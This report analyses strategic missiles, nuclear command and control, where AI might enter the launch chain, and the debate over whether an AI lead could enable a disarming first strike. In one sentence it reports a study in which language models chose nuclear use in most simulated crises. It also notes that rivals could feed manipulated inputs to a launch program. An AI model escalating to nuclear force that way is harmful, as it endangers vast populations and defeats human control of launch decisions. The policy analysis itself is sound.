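# Autonomous control of strategic missiles: offence, defence and deterrence

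## Strategic missiles, their chain of command and what deterrence requires

A strategic missile is a long-range missile, usually nuclear-armed, that a country launches from a silo, a mobile launcher, a submarine or an aircraft. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of them have built strategic missiles. Governments keep these missiles mainly for deterrence, which means trying to prevent an attack by convincing any potential attacker that enough weapons would survive to retaliate. Deterrence depends on both the missiles and nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces.

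### The missiles

Most strategic missiles are ballistic. A rocket drives the missile upward for a few minutes, then burns out and drops away, and the warheads coast through space and fall on their targets. The land-based ones with the longest range are called intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs. One launched from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the US Congressional Research Service, and a missile from a submarine close to the American coast might take half that. Flight time limits how long the other side has to react. Whether a missile would survive an attack depends mostly on where it is based.

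The United States keeps its ICBMs in silos, concrete and steel shafts that protect a missile from anything but a close hit. *World nuclear forces*, a survey by Kristensen and Korda (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the force at 400 Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each. A silo is easy to keep in touch with and quick to fire from, but its position is fixed and known to the rival, so an accurate warhead can destroy it. The more warheads its missile carries, the more tempting a target it is. An attacker who uses one or two warheads on a Minuteman silo removes one American warhead. Russia's old RS-20V can carry up to ten, so a single hit on a fully loaded one would remove ten.

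Mobile launchers are heavy vehicles that carry a missile by road. Russia fields its Yars missile in silos and on such vehicles, and China has a mobile version of its DF-41. The vehicle has no concrete around it, so a nuclear explosion some distance away would wreck it. Movement protects it, because an attacker must know where it will be when the warhead lands, about half an hour after firing. A launcher parked in its garrison lacks this protection and is an easier target than a silo.

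Submarines at sea are the hardest to destroy because an attacker has to find them first, but each carries many weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Britain has one missile submarine at sea at any given time, carrying about 40 warheads. Sinking it would remove every British warhead then on patrol. The United States has 14 such submarines, of which two are usually in long-term maintenance.

A cruise missile flies under engine power, like a small pilotless aircraft, and is slow. Russia claimed that its nuclear-powered Burevestnik covered 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in a test in October 2025, an average of about 930 kilometres an hour, which is roughly the speed of an airliner. Kristensen and Korda think the missile is probably several years from deployment. Bombers carry many nuclear cruise missiles. They are hard to destroy in the air but vulnerable on the ground, as Ukraine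 showed in 2025 when its conventionally armed drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers at their bases.

A glide vehicle is launched on a ballistic rocket, separates from it, and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at very high speed. Its flight time is comparable to a ballistic missile's, but defenders find it harder to predict where it is going. Russia has deployed its Avangard glide vehicle in 12 converted ICBM silos. Manoeuvring helps a weapon get past defences, but until launch an Avangard is as exposed to a first attack as any other missile in a silo.

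Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads available for use: Russia 4,400, the United States 3,700, China 620, France 290, Britain 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. China's arsenal is growing fastest. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), China could have at least as many ICBMs as Russia or the United States by about 2030, but even if it were to pass 1,000 warheads by then, it would hold only about a quarter of either country's present stockpile. New START, the treaty that limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the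 United States did. By September, Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, could point to no constructive American engagement with Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

### From a sensor report to a launch

The American launch procedure is unusually well documented. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the written rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper. The Department of Defense reaffirmed the rule in 2024.

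If Russia launched ICBMs at the United States, an infrared satellite would detect the rockets' hot plumes after about one minute and immediately send the data to several warning centres, according to a timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020). These centres include NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. By the fourth minute, people on their warning teams would have to report whether they had no, medium or high confidence in the alarm.

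If they do, an emergency conference connects the president with the defense secretary, senior commanders and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's main military adviser. These officials describe the attack, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The president can choose a prepared plan from a book in the "football", a case carried by a nearby military aide, or ask Strategic Command for a different option if there is time. There may not be enough time, as some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of the half-hour.

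The president then gives identifying codes from a card known as the "biscuit", and the order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command. Accounts differ on who checks it. According to Brookings (2020), the secretary of defense or another official generally verifies that the order came from the president. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose Cannons* that the launch protocol skips the secretary, even though the statute places the secretary in the chain of command unless the president directs otherwise. Either way, verification only establishes who gave the order, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule it. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. General Mark Milley, when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he was in the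 "chain of communication", not the chain of command.

Strategic Command passes the order to the crews, who launch the missiles. Andrew Brown, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, puts this last step at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. A 30-minute flight therefore leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes, respectively, for all the earlier steps. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, no one can countermand the order afterwards, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

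The time limit applies only if a president wants to launch on warning, which means firing before the first enemy warhead lands. Nothing obliges a president to do so. The Council on Foreign Relations notes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that American forces could withstand an initial attack and that presidents need not rely on a prompt launch. Submarines and airborne bombers make waiting possible. China would struggle to launch most of its arsenal that quickly, since it is thought to store the vast majority of its warheads apart from their missiles. Of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that Kristensen and Korda believe are on high alert worldwide, nearly all are Russian or American.

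The president's few minutes to decide are a small part of nuclear command and control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists five functions in US doctrine: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, warns that machines may shape a leader's picture of events long before any conference begins. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that command and control involves 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. These systems have to work before, during and after an attack.

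### What deterrence requires

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. It is a counterforce attack, meaning that it targets weapons and their command rather than cities. A second strike is retaliation with whatever survives. Deterrence depends on the second strike, so the size of an arsenal before an attack is a poor guide to how well it deters.

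The size of an arsenal still matters, though. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of a state's warheads, a state with 1,000 would have 50 left, while a state with 50 would have two or three. An attacker might therefore come close to disarming a small arsenal with a strike that would leave a large one well able to retaliate.

Surviving weapons also need an order to launch. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 warheads survive and that there is a one-in-ten chance that no order reaches any of them. The average is 36, but the attacker would actually face either 40 warheads or none. A single failure in the command network could therefore cancel a second strike that the loss of individual launchers would only shrink. The *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies raises the danger that cyberattacks might in principle cut forces off from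 their leaders. One response it considers is for leaders to give field commanders launch authority in advance. That would make the order more likely to get out, but more people could then give it wrongly.

The third requirement is that a rival believes retaliation would follow an attack. A rival who doubts that the weapons would survive, or that the order to launch them would arrive, is not deterred even if both would. The rival may also doubt that any leader would retaliate after a devastating attack, since doing so would not undo the damage. Governments have to reveal enough to convince rivals without revealing so much that they help an attacker. Submarines are attractive partly because a government can make their existence known while keeping their locations secret. Some governments have recently chosen to reveal less. Britain stopped publishing its warhead numbers in 2021, and France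 announced in March 2026 that it would do the same while enlarging its arsenal.

Deterrence also depends on the missile owner's confidence that it can retaliate. Shanahan argues that if a rival used AI to locate mobile launchers or submerged submarines reliably, the owner could lose that confidence, and both sides could have more incentive to strike first. Fear of being tracked may have some of this effect even if the tracking works less well than claimed, because a government that wrongly believes its submarines can be found has the same reason to consider firing early as one that is right.

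Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. It requires more than peacetime deterrence does. A government that expects peace sees attacking as terrible compared with staying at peace. Once it thinks war is coming anyway, it compares striking first with being struck first. If its missiles are vulnerable, striking first may look less terrible, and its rival can reason the same way. The roundtable's *Introduction* defines strategic stability, a broader concept, as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict.

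The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of preventing it. Nuclear forces involve two such balances, one between missiles and the interceptors used to stop them, and one between an attacker's search for launchers and the owner's efforts to hide or protect them. Deterrence is most stable when missiles are cheap compared with interceptors and launchers are cheap to hide compared with the cost of finding them, because retaliation would get through and a first strike could not prevent it. Better missiles undermine this stability if they help an attacker destroy the other side's launchers, or cut the links to them, before it can retaliate, but better performance alone does not.

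### Automation, autonomy and a missile nobody steers

An automated machine carries out a fixed procedure once certain conditions are met, while an autonomous machine chooses among actions in circumstances its designers did not specifically list. A satellite that sends its data to a warning centre as soon as it detects a missile's exhaust plume is automated. A program that chose a response based on an ambiguous radar track and the state of a diplomatic crisis would be autonomous.

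Some systems fall between automation and autonomy. A program that has learned from examples to recognise rocket plumes doesn't follow a list of cases, but it has very little to decide if it can only alert a human analyst. The degree of autonomy is also a poor measure of danger. A crude tripwire connected directly to the launchers would be pure automation, yet far more alarming than a sophisticated planning program whose output a staff officer reads and can reject. The Soviet Perimeter system, which was meant to send a retaliatory order if the leadership had been killed, used no modern AI.

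A ballistic missile already flies to its target without human guidance. Instruments on board measure its acceleration, and a computer works out its position and speed and steers it until burnout. After that, gravity mostly determines its path. The missile normally can't be recalled after launch, whereas a bomber crew can turn back at any point before releasing its weapons. If "autonomous control" meant only that a weapon guides itself to its target, ICBMs, around which deterrence developed, would have had it for more than sixty years.

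A claim that autonomy has changed deterrence must therefore concern some other job. A machine might judge whether an attack is under way, assign missiles to targets and time them to arrive together as a salvo, redirect weapons in flight as a defence responds, or decide whether to fire. These jobs affect deterrence differently. Better coordination of a salvo could threaten a rival's launchers or overload its defences without changing who has authority to launch. Handing a machine the decision to fire would change who or what the rival has to deter, without affecting the missiles' accuracy.

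## Finding out which parts of missile control are automated

The claim that AI controls a country's missiles could mean that software detects rocket plumes in satellite images, chooses the targets, or can launch without human approval. To judge the claim, one has to split missile control into functions and find out what a machine does in each. The five functions in American doctrine are too broad for this because "situation monitoring" covers both a satellite detecting heat and an officer concluding that an attack has begun. A more useful list has eight functions: detecting a launch, assessing it, proposing options, authorising a response, transmitting the order, launching, steering the weapons in flight and assessing the damage.

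For each function, it helps to ask whether a human can stop the machine, how much time that person would have, and what information they would have from other sources. An officer who has a veto but only 30 seconds to use it, and who sees only the program's conclusion, has little real control, even though a government could truthfully say that there was a human in the loop.

### The eight functions

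Machines have helped to detect attacks since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes an early air-defence network whose computers tracked aircraft from radar data. By the 1970s, American satellites used automated pattern recognition to tell missile plumes from background clutter. A program that had learned from examples might pick out fainter or less familiar signals, which would change the chances of a missed attack and of a false alarm, as well as the minutes of warning. "Detection" can also mean finding a rival's launchers before a war. Better detection in this sense would change how many weapons a first strike destroys.

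Assessment means judging whether a signal is an attack and, if so, how big. The United States wants warning from at least two independent kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radars, because the same fault is unlikely to produce a false reading in both. Software already helps combine their data, and the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that distinguishes missile trajectories in cluttered conditions. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warnings clearer and give leaders more time to confer. But if a program merged all the data into one score and officers saw nothing else, they would lose the benefit of having two kinds of sensor. Autonomy in assessment would change the rate of false alarms and the time left to decide. Hays's highest risk category includes opaque automated assessment that drives a launch on warning, as well as launching without human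 authorisation.

People still prepare the options from which an American president chooses. Hays suggests that AI could simulate how an adversary might react to each option and point out less obvious options. A more autonomous planner could write a new plan during a crisis, assigning the surviving weapons to targets. This would change how many warheads each target receives, and so how much damage a given number of surviving weapons could do. A leader could reject the plan but, with only minutes to decide, would need staff who could produce another without the software.

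Most people who worry about AI and nuclear weapons are thinking of machines authorising a launch. At present, machines do very little in this role beyond connecting the president to advisers and helping to verify the president's identity. Giving a machine authority to launch would change both the chance of retaliation after a real attack and the chance of a launch when there has been no attack. The Soviet Perimeter system was a partial step towards giving machines this authority.

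The Pentagon's command centre turns an American president's order into a short encrypted code called an emergency action message. It sends the message by several routes at once, including satellite links and very low frequency radio, which can reach submerged submarines. If some links failed, more autonomous software could find a new route, making the order more likely to reach the surviving weapons. Hays rates this a medium risk because rerouting might accidentally cut out important decision-makers and so shift authority to somebody else. Nobody could review each choice of route in the seconds available, so officials would have to limit the software's choices beforehand.

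Launching still requires people. American crews check the message against sealed codes, and two crew members must act together. The code check can confirm that the order is genuine, but not that the attack is. Most American weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent arming without the right code. Hays notes that their designers meant them to slow things down. Replacing the crew with a machine would remove two people who could refuse, and for land-based missiles it would save at most the two minutes that Brown allows for this step. Automating the crew's role could affect how quickly the surviving weapons fire, how many of them fire, and the chance of an unauthorised launch.

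Ballistic missiles already steer automatically. Autonomy would mean a vehicle that chose its own manoeuvres when a defence reacted, or a salvo whose missiles swapped targets after some had failed. It would change leakage (the share of warheads that get past a defence) and the share of targets destroyed. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, claims that Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and the American Dark Eagle already use "AI-enabled technologies" to adjust their flight, but it gives no technical evidence. Engineers used one of the technologies it lists, adaptive control, long before modern AI to adjust a vehicle's controls as flight conditions changed. Nobody can recall an ICBM to correct its choices.

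After an attack, commanders need to know what was hit and what they have left. American sensors for detecting nuclear explosions are mainly on GPS satellites. Hays expects AI could combine satellite, radar and signals intelligence to estimate almost immediately which forces survived. This would affect how many more warheads an attacker fired and how well the victim used its remaining ones. There may be more time for checking at this stage, although a leader who wrongly believed that few weapons were left might hurry to use them.

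### The public record in 2026

Evidence about AI in nuclear command comes from official statements, contracts and outsiders' inferences. An official may describe a planned system that is never built, a contract may cover work only loosely connected to nuclear weapons, and an inference may be a guess.

The American record is the fullest. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also saw opportunities to move towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, with humans keeping authority. This was a statement of intent, and Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points of nuclear command.

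Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, unless "directly" excludes tools that only support human decisions. Shanahan does expect AI to enter the nuclear systems over the next decade, and calls its indirect integration through neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems "all but certain".

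In June 2026, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. Some AI work is going on inside American nuclear command, but the one use they name is cybersecurity for the command network, which does not involve judging attacks or choosing responses.

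In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, calls the slogan of keeping AI out of nuclear command "profoundly wrong". He wants AI throughout the system, especially in early warning, while the president keeps the decision to use the weapons. His recommendation doesn't prove that anyone has followed it. Pranay Vaddi, a former National Security Council official, says in the same conversation that how each country is integrating AI into its military is a well-kept secret.

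Contracts provide a little more information, but are easy to over-read. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US Air Force awarded Rhombus Power a $200 million contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making". In military writing, "strategic" often means nuclear, but it can also just mean high-level. The magazine connects the contract with "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles before launch by sabotage, cyberattack or air strikes. It has evidence that Rhombus tracks North Korean launches for an unnamed government client, but it infers the link to American nuclear command.

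According to the same article, a Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. That rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. Good average performance is also not enough in nuclear command, where decision-makers need assurance about the worst case, as Andrew Fishberg, an AI researcher at MIT, argues in *On the Horizon*, by Ahmed, Badu and colleagues (2025).

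The evidence suggests that China has not given a machine the authority to launch missiles. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which was for nuclear decisions. The military did want AI for decision aids, drone swarms and networks that combine data from many units. The study is useful evidence about China's general priorities but weaker evidence about nuclear command, because the most secret projects are the least likely to appear in published requests. China also agreed publicly with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

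Less evidence is available for Russia, whose officials have said much more about new weapons than about the software behind warning and command. ChinaTalk asserts in the introduction to its interview that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Even if Russia does need one, that does not show it has put modern AI into the chain.

### Would a government automate the launch decision?

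AI Frontiers argues that governments will use AI widely in support roles but that people will still make the launch decision. One reason is that rivals could try to fool a launch program by manipulating its inputs, and nobody has data from past nuclear wars to train one on. It also argues that leaders rarely want to give up their most important power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. Armed forces want AI for repeatedly finding and hitting moving targets, but nuclear planners usually choose large targets in advance, so they feel less pressure to automate.

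On this view, studies of how AI models behave with launch authority are irrelevant to the commentary's question, which is whether a government would ever give a model that authority. The commentary mentions one such study from King's College London, in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises.

The political argument is convincing for a leader who expects to survive and stay in contact with the forces. It is less convincing for one who fears being killed in the opening minutes of a war, the fear that Perimeter addressed. It also covers only deliberate delegation. If AI has shaped a leader's intelligence reports unnoticed, as Shanahan fears, the leader cannot refuse to rely on it. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still base the decision on an assessment written largely by a program. The available evidence therefore supports the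 prediction about launch authority better than it supports any general reassurance about human control.

### Weapons that travel for hours or days

Russia's Burevestnik cruise missile and Poseidon underwater vehicle involve a separate kind of autonomy. Such weapons can be highly autonomous in navigation without making any decision about whether to attack. Each has a nuclear power unit, which gives it a very long range, and must find its way for hours or days, perhaps without any human contact. This may require few decisions by the weapon. Cruise missiles have followed preset routes for decades, and a Burevestnik might do the same over a much greater distance.

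Most of what is public about Burevestnik's performance comes from the Russian government, including the claim that it flew 14,000 kilometres in October 2025. According to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, told Vladimir Putin that the missile had carried out all the necessary manoeuvres and that testing was successfully complete. Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say* reports that Putin told him to start preparing the infrastructure for deployment. The defence ministry released no footage of the flight.

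The missile's earlier test record was poor. Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of 'Burevestnik' cruise missile*, citing US intelligence and Western analysts, reports at least 13 tests by 2019, of which only two were partly successful. An explosion at a Russian test range in August 2019 killed five nuclear engineers and two servicemen. Russia never identified the weapon, but the United States said it was Burevestnik.

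Gerasimov's announcement that testing was complete may have been premature. In May 2026 Putin described the work on both weapons as "in the final stage". In August, The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported that both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record test data, were at an airfield on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. A Norwegian analyst thought this might mean another test, though the aircraft are evidence only of preparations.

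Poseidon is an uncrewed vehicle about 20 metres long that can carry a nuclear warhead. Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the Khabarovsk, the submarine supposed to carry Poseidon, was on sea trials in the White Sea by August 2026. *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* (El Cronista) reports that the submarine can hold up to six Poseidons but still has to pass its trials and be accepted by the navy. In late October, the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026), relayed a report from the Russian newspaper Izvestia that Poseidon tests were continuing, probably from an older submarine. Experts in that report expected the first Poseidons to go on duty at sea before 2030.

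Published estimates of Poseidon's speed range from 60 to 100 knots, and El Cronista gives its range as up to 10,000 kilometres. Travelling that distance would take three to four days at 60 to 70 knots and more than two days at 100 knots, compared with half an hour for an ICBM. Governments could agree to a ceasefire while a Poseidon was still on its way, so it matters whether anyone could call it back. Neither Putin nor Gerasimov addressed this in the announcements that TASS and Castanet reported.

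Dmitry Boltenkov, one of Izvestia's experts, inferred that a Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean and begin its mission when a signal arrived. It would need a receiver to do this, and very low frequency radio can reach it under water. But it might accept an order to start and still be unable to accept one to stop. If contact failed, a vehicle that stayed put until it received an order would be far less dangerous than one with instructions to attack when the signals ceased. No public evidence shows which orders Poseidon accepts.

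A Poseidon waiting at sea would contribute to deterrence mainly by adding to the weapons that survive a first strike. William Alberque, a former NATO arms-control official, also sees a possible second-strike role for it, as Gazzetta reported in *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*. Interceptors built for ballistic missiles could not stop it, but an attacker could destroy all six vehicles by sinking the submarine before it released them. Burevestnik might get past defences by taking an unexpected route, but it too would be exposed at its base before launch. Neither weapon needs AI in the launch decision to have these effects.

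### Filling in the list for one system

Suppose that Country A announces that an autonomous system controls its missiles and that its rival, Country B, could not retaliate if attacked. Missiles take 30 minutes to fly between the two. The table gives invented details of what an inspector might find. Minutes are counted from when B launches an attack, except in the last two rows, which concern A's own missiles after it has fired them.

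The inspector would find no machine with authority to launch. People cannot intervene while the system routes the order or while the missiles are in flight, but both stages come after a human decision. The weakest point before that decision is the assessment, because the duty officer has to accept or reject the program's conclusion by minute 5 and the radar provides no data until minute 10. A's leader can wait for the radar data, and has much better control by doing so. On the claim about B, automation in flight and in damage assessment could help A destroy more of B's weapons. The rest of the system mostly affects whether and how A fires.

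| Function | What the machine does | Can a person stop it, and in what time? | Independent information | Quantity it could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Flags rocket plumes in satellite images at minute 1 | Yes, an analyst has 1 minute to reject the alert | The raw images, but no second sensor yet | Missed attacks, false alarms and warning time |
| Assessing | Gives a probability that an attack is under way | Yes, a duty officer can overrule it until minute 5 | None before the radar reports at minute 10 | False alarms and time left to decide |
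| Proposing options | Ranks three plans for the leader | Yes, the leader can ask for others until minute 15 | Staff officers with plans they wrote themselves | Warheads assigned to each target |
| Authorising | Nothing | The leader decides by minute 15 | The radar report, if the leader waits for it | None, because the decision stays human |
| Transmitting | Finds working links for the order | No, it takes a few seconds | None | Chance that the order reaches surviving weapons |
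| Launching | Nothing | Two crew members have 2 minutes and either can refuse | Codes that prove the order is genuine, but nothing about the attack | None, because the crew still fires the missiles |
| Steering | Reassigns targets when some missiles in the salvo fail | No, not after launch | None | Leakage and the share of targets destroyed |
| Assessing damage | Estimates from satellite images which targets survived | Yes, analysts have several hours | Seismic records, which show explosions but not what they destroyed | Warheads needed for a second salvo |

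## Testing the claim that an attack would be too large to answer

People who call a missile attack unanswerable may mean that the victim could not stop it or that the victim could not retaliate. Only the claim about retaliation threatens deterrence, because deterrence depends on the victim's ability to strike back.

### An unstoppable attack can still bring retaliation

Large missile attacks have been unstoppable for decades, even without autonomous control. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States has 44 missile interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If it aimed each one at a different warhead, it would stop about 24. New START allowed Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, so more than 98 per cent of an attack on that scale would get through.

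Neither country could attack the other safely, however. Rose Gottemoeller (2021), who negotiated New START for the United States, explains in the *Texas National Security Review* that both countries keep their ICBMs on such high alert that if one launched, the other would too, so neither could get away with a disarming first strike. Submarines at sea give each side another way to retaliate.

Suppose Country A fires 1,000 warheads at Country B, which has no missile defence. B has 200 missiles in silos and one submarine at sea with 40 warheads. If A destroys every silo, B can still fire the submarine's 40 warheads. Firing 2,000 warheads would leave B with the same 40, because A still couldn't find the submarine. Autonomous coordination of the salvo wouldn't help A destroy the submarine either.

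To prevent retaliation, A would need some other capability. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. A could destroy all of B's nuclear weapons before B used them, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable B's command network, or it could build a missile defence able to stop whatever B had left. Disabling the network might not be enough. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Perimeter system was also meant to make retaliation possible after such an attack.

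### The case that AI could disarm a rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, states the boldest version of the claim in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a country that led in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces pre-emptively without suffering significant casualties.

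His argument depends on both research and production. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories would then multiply, the economy might grow by tens of per cent a year, and the leading country could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. On these assumptions, a lead of one to three years would be decisive. A few months might be enough if AI improved very rapidly by doing its own research.

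Aschenbrenner supports this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and an attacker that missed even one nuclear missile in every hundred might lose several cities. His other example, Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, has the same problem. The defenders reportedly intercepted 99 per cent, which would still let about three through. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much frictions would slow things down, but he doesn't think a decisive advantage would require "godlike" advances.

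Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, assumes less about AI. He imagines the mid-2030s, with systems that automate most programming and office work but are not necessarily superintelligent. His argument doesn't depend on progress in robotics. He lists six things that an attacker must achieve at the same time:

- prevent the victim from launching on warning;
- locate and destroy its submarines;
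- locate and destroy its mobile launchers;
- destroy all its silos;
- intercept the missiles that survive;
- overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral and political reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept countries from being able to stop a rival's retaliation. If each interceptor costs ten times as much as the missile it stops, the victim can cheaply build more missiles than the attacker can afford to intercept. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. If only the attacker had such AI, its interceptors could become cheaper than the victim's missiles. He estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to turn it into a disarming capability. That country might then never have to attack, because a rival that knew it couldn't retaliate might give in to threats.

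### Where the two sides disagree

Winter-Levy and Lalwani made the opposing case in a 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, and again in the March 2026 interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)*. They accept that AI could help with almost every part of a disarming strike, but argue that the attacker would have to succeed at every part at once, without a rehearsal, against a country with years of practice at protecting its weapons. Much of that protection is cheap and needs no advanced AI.

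In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reply directly to Aschenbrenner. They are unsure whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could disarm a nuclear power. The weapons are old technology and nobody can hack them directly, since they aren't connected to networks, but the systems that carry launch orders may be more vulnerable. Goldstein and Salib also expect threatened governments to protect their arsenals better, or to take desperate measures such as giving more people authority to launch.

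Goldstein and Salib argue that AGI is either less decisive or more dangerous than people who want to win the race to build it suppose. The winner cannot dominate other nuclear powers if nuclear deterrence survives, and those powers will take enormous risks to preserve deterrence if AGI threatens to end it. The two also argue that a country with superior AI could win proxy wars even with every nuclear arsenal intact, because its rivals couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over lesser interests. A rival might leave such a victory unanswered, but only because it had decided that the stakes didn't justify using its nuclear weapons.

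The sceptics and Pimpale reach different conclusions, but each concedes a point to the other. Pimpale acknowledges that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually much easier than building a defence against retaliation, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion. They disagree mainly about how fast rival states could move. For Winter-Levy, the question is whether AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than threatened states can respond. Pimpale expects the country with better AI to win that contest because it could answer each new countermeasure more quickly.

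Pimpale asks whether a disarming strike could become technically practical, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani also ask whether a leader would be confident enough to order one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* roughly answers yes to the first question and no to the second, arguing that a large technological lead could make the strike possible, but that its success would not be certain enough to justify the risk.

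### Seven assumptions behind a disarming strike

| Assumption | Question for anyone making the claim |
|---|---|
| Enough missiles and warheads exist | Could the attacker cover every target and keep some weapons in reserve? |
| Software can substitute for production | How much cost and time would remain if design work were free? |
| The attacker hits all forces at once | Could any of the victim's forces fire after the attack began? |
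| The victim does not adapt | When would the victim notice, and how long would it need to respond? |
| Other nuclear states stay out | Which arsenals would the attacker leave untouched? |
| The attacker trusts an untested system | What evidence, short of a war, would show that the whole plan worked? |
| Some retaliation is tolerable | How many warheads could land before the attack seemed a mistake? |

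A's attack is limited by its number of warheads, which autonomy doesn't increase. If B had 400 silos and A planned to use two warheads on each, A would need 800 for the silos alone. Software that reassigned warheads after failures could reduce that number, but not below 400 if each warhead can destroy only one silo. A would also want a reserve, because in Pimpale's scenario the victim surrenders out of fear of the weapons the attacker still has. Russia and the United States, with thousands of warheads each, could meet both needs more easily than any other state.

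It is harder to tell whether software can substitute for production. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of their spending AI might affect. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent, and administration and sales for 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work for nothing, the companies would still have to pay for production, which makes up the other 31 to 51 per cent. To reach Pimpale's tenfold cost reduction, AI would also have to eliminate about two-thirds of production costs at one company and four-fifths at the other.

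Pimpale answers that production costs also include a lot of intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Research and testing make up much of the difference, and the manufacturer has few sales over which to spread their cost.

However, that explanation weakens the case for an AI advantage in mass production. Suppose an interceptor costs $1 billion to design and $100,000 to make. If a country buys 100, the design adds $10 million to the price of each, and AI that made design free would save 99 per cent of the total. If it buys 100,000, the number of space-based interceptors Pimpale has in mind, the design adds only $10,000 to each, and free design would save 9 per cent. A country without advanced AI would get most of the savings by buying in bulk. For AI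 to give its owner a large cost advantage at this scale, it would have to make factories and materials cheaper as well as design.

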